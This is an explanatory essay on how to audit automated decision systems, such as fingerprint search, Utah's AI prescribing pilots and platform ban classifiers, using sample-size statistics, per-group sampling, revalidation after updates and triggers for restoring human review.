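The FBI planned to monitor accuracy after the rollout with periodic samples and audits. It had kept the submitted prints so that staff could recheck them, but once the system was fully operational, it would permanently keep only a log of each search and answer. An examiner can't compare prints from a log, so auditors would have to select their sample before the system deleted the images. Deleting the images protects the privacy of the people searched but also removes evidence of mistakes. A platform faces the same conflict when deciding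 how long to keep a banned user's messages.

Utah is reducing physician review of AI prescriptions in stages. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks weekly samples (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the reviews in the middle stage are daily.

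The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions. At first, two independent physicians approve each prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the software has agreed with physicians in at least 95% of cases and missed no "hard stops", which are rules that exclude some patients, such as those who are pregnant. In the final stage, monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions. The binding conditions are in the safety protocol incorporated in the state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company, which the parties can amend in writing.

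It is better to base the move to the next stage on results than on a timetable, but 100 patients are too few to prove much. If ten of them should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all ten, it could still be missing up to one in four such cases. If physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%.

Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a physician who sees the software's proposal first may accept it for the same reasons that radiologists accepted wrong ratings. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but some of that agreement could have arisen this way. To check, physicians could write down their own choice for a sample of patients before seeing the proposal. They could also record whether each disagreement was dangerous or only a preference for a different cream.

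### How many cases an audit needs

The limit of 3 ÷ n for tests without errors also applies to audits. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Finding no errors in 3,000 random bans therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.1% of bans are wrong, which still allows up to about 100 wrongful bans in 100,000. To show that at most one ban in 10,000 is wrong, auditors would need about 30,000 cases without an error. At five minutes per case, the smaller sample would take 250 hours and the larger one 2,500.

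A platform that insists on a perfect sample will often fail a good system. If 0.05% of bans are wrong, which is half the limit, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. Larger samples can allow for some:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

With 17,000 cases and up to ten errors allowed, the same system would pass about 76% of the time. The auditors have to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before they start. If a platform draws 3,000 cases every month and publishes the first result with no errors, a system with an error rate of 0.1% has a 46% chance of passing within a year.

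A sample's size matters much more than the share of decisions it covers. For Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, an error-free sample of 3,000 would give the same limit of 0.1%, or up to 11,400 wrongful bans. A fixed percentage, like Utah's minimum of 10%, produces too small a sample for a new programme and an unnecessarily large one for a huge programme. If the software issues 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 20, and finding no errors in them wouldn't rule out an error rate of nearly 14%. For Anthropic, 10% would mean reading 1.14 million cases.

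OSAC lets agencies choose their own sample size and tells them to consider the accuracy of the system, the acceptable risk, the type of search and the size of the database. That is reasonable for a general standard, but an agency can comply with a sample far too small to detect the errors it cares about.

### When auditors make more mistakes than the software

All these calculations assume that the auditors are right. Suppose a sample of 30,000 bans includes 30 wrongful ones, and the auditors recognise all 30 but also judge 1% of the correct bans to be wrongful. They will report about 330 wrongful bans, an error rate of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. A larger sample would not correct this, because the auditors would still misjudge the same share of correct bans.

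A second reviewer can recheck the 330 disputed cases but may repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. If second reviewers did this as often as latent print examiners, who repeated 15% of wrong exclusions, about 45 correct bans would still count as wrongful, more than the 30 real errors.

Auditors can also be too lenient. If they approve half of the wrongful bans they see, finding no errors in 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 0.2%. Rechecking disputed cases doesn't catch the bans they wrongly approved, because nobody disputed them.

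In theory, a platform can measure the auditors' error rates on cases with known answers and correct the result:

true error rate = (reported rate − auditors' false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real errors they catch − auditors' false alarm rate)

If auditors report errors in 1.1% of cases, catch every real error and have a false alarm rate of 1%, the true error rate is about 0.1%. It would be 0.05% if the false alarm rate were 1.05%, and 0.2% if the false alarm rate were 0.9%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 150,000 cases with known answers.

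To establish a very low error rate, auditors need evidence that leaves little to judgment, such as the disputed prints that NIST's examiners compared. For a fraud ban, auditors could ask the bank whether the cardholder confirmed the payment. Harassment bans often can't be checked this way, so a platform can honestly report only how often independent reviewers disagreed with them. It should not present a 1% disagreement rate as proof that 99% of the bans were right.

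### Separate samples for groups and actions

A general sample can miss differences in error rates between groups, like those found in face recognition. Suppose a platform issues 100,000 bans, 2,000 of them to people who write in a particular language. If 5% of those 2,000 bans are wrong and all the others are right, the overall error rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 bans would contain about 60 from this group and perhaps three errors, too few to reveal the pattern reliably. A separate sample of 500 bans from the group would contain about 25 errors.

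Auditors have to check more cases when they measure the error rate for each group separately. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten groups takes at least 30,000 cases, and for a small group the auditors may have to check every ban. To calculate the overall error rate, the platform then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all bans. Otherwise, the groups it sampled most heavily would count too much.

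Auditors should also sample each type of action separately. If a platform removes 99 posts for every account it bans, a random sample of 3,000 actions will include only about 30 bans. Even if all 30 were correct, nearly 10% of the platform's bans could be wrong.

Utah corrected a similar weakness in an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians originally had to review 250 prescriptions in total before the software could act alone. Only ten of those might have been for a given group of drugs, which could show only that the error rate for that group was no higher than 26%. The state now requires 250 for each group, which could lower that limit to about 1.2%. Once the software acts alone, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

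One wrongly listed picture can lead to thousands of bans, so auditors could also group bans by picture, rule or spam campaign and examine a few from each group.

### Looking for cases the system missed

Violations are rare below the lower threshold, so a random sample contains few of them. Auditors can save time by reading more of the cases just under the threshold, which correspond to OSAC's high-scoring non-hits, but they must still read some of the lower-scoring cases.

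A platform might dismiss a million accounts, 20,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Its auditors check 2,000 of these and find 40 violators, then check 1,000 of the other 980,000 and find one. The first result suggests 400 missed violators near the threshold. The second suggests another 980, but that estimate rests on a single case, so the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500. Checking only the accounts near the threshold would have given a precise estimate of what may be the smaller group of missed violators.

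Testers can also plant cases with known answers. They could check whether RISC meets the FBI's requirement to return the right candidate at least 98% of the time by searching it with prints from people known to be in its file. About 150 such searches without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, provided the prints were as poor as the ones officers take at the roadside. A platform could plant known violations in the same way, though these would reveal little about kinds of abuse the testers had not thought of.

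The Forensic Science Regulator suggests using a new algorithm to repeat earlier searches that found nothing, since it may find records the old one missed. Examiners then have to separate those records from ones added to the database after the first search. A platform could likewise run a new classifier on old messages if it still has them. Comparing the results will not reveal insults that both versions miss, so the platform also needs reports from users.

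### When an update voids the test

A threshold is valid only for the software that produced the scores in the test. If a new version gives every comparison a slightly higher score, an unchanged threshold will accept more matches, including more false ones. The British guidance therefore allows validation only on the final production version. Each later update needs an evaluation, and any update likely to affect accuracy needs further validation. For other updates, a smaller check may be enough, such as running the old and new versions side by side.

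OSAC recommends testing the system again every year and after upgrades to its major parts. Those parts include the software that grades images and places minutiae, because a change there can alter the match score even if the matcher stays the same. Similarly, a probe that reads an AI model's internal numbers needs a new test when the developer retrains the model, even if the probe is unchanged. Rewording a platform's rules can also invalidate an earlier test of its AI filter, because some of the old labels may now be wrong.

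Companies that update their classifiers every few weeks can't read 30,000 cases for each update. Instead, they can run the old and new versions on the same accounts and have auditors read only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose an audit has shown that at most ten of the old version's 10,000 bans were wrong. On the same accounts, the new version would drop 200 of these bans and add 400. If auditors find that 40 of the added bans would be wrong, then at least 0.39% of the new version's bans would be wrong, although 96% of them are the same as before. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so companies still need a full audit from time to time.

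A new version of an algorithm should not trigger automatic action while it is being compared with the old one. The British guidance calls for a short period in which both versions process live work before the police switch over completely. It also requires a report of any differences in their output, because criminal procedure rules make these differences subject to disclosure.

If software fails validation, the guidance allows users to reconsider their requirements, change the method or add safeguards, as long as they write a new specification and validation plan. Relaxing a requirement can be sensible if it was unrealistic. But a platform that raises its permitted error rate after every failed test no longer has a limit, so it should have to publish the old target along with the new one.

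### When to bring reviewers back

Utah's rules end automatic prescribing at once after a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. The company must report the event within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Such a rule works because it leaves little to decide during an emergency, when the company may be tempted to wait for more evidence.

Wrongful bans seldom cause a dramatic incident, so a platform also needs a statistical trigger for returning to full human review. Suppose auditors check 1,000 random bans a week and normally confirm about one error. If the trigger is five confirmed errors in a week, chance alone would set it off about once in five years. If the error rate jumped from 0.1% to 1%, there would be a 97% chance of detecting the change in the first week. A rise to 0.3% would take five weeks to detect on average, so the platform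 should also add up errors over longer periods.

A sudden rise in bans under one rule, a shift in the distribution of scores or a run of successful appeals can point to a problem before the audit does, so each should prompt a check. An update should never be used for automatic bans until it has passed its own test.

A platform that issues millions of bans can't suddenly have people review them all, but it could bring back human review for only the affected rule or language, and replace automatic bans with temporary limits until reviewers catch up. It would also have to re-examine the bans issued since the last satisfactory audit, because fixing the fault doesn't restore accounts that were wrongly banned.

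### Who should see the results

People who build or buy a system have reasons to want it to pass its tests. Under the British guidance, the person who approves the validation must not belong to the Home Office team that provides the system, have designed or carried out the tests, or have an interest in the outcome. Each local fingerprint bureau then repeats some of the tests with its own staff. If the software does worse there than in the central tests, the bureau must find out why.

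According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah's AI office tries to make a product fail before approval and, if the product uses generative AI, also asks for the company's own test cases. During the pilot, the company files monthly safety summaries, and independent auditors examine decision logs without patients' names. The auditors can check whether the software followed its rules, but they can't ask patients whether the information in the logs was true.

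Utah publishes its agreements with the companies, which lets other experts challenge the terms. Doctors outside the state's medical licensing board, as well as its members, can see how many cases a physician must review before the software acts alone. In April 2026, the board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

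The British guidance also says that validation results should be published. Platforms have good reason to keep exact score thresholds confidential, and perhaps also the languages in which a classifier misses the most abuse, because publishing them could help people evade detection. That risk is a weak reason to withhold the share of bans that audits found to be wrong, since a spammer gains little from knowing it. Regulators and independent auditors should still see the confidential figures, because unequal miss rates mean some users get less protection than others.

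OSAC recommends telling users and partner agencies when an error has affected the accuracy of the database, and explaining the remaining risk. Similarly, a platform that discovers a faulty rule should restore the affected accounts and notify their owners, including those who never appealed.

The British guidance suggests a document of about two pages for courts, describing the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. A ban notice could include a much shorter version that states how many bans under the same rule the platform has audited and how many were wrong.
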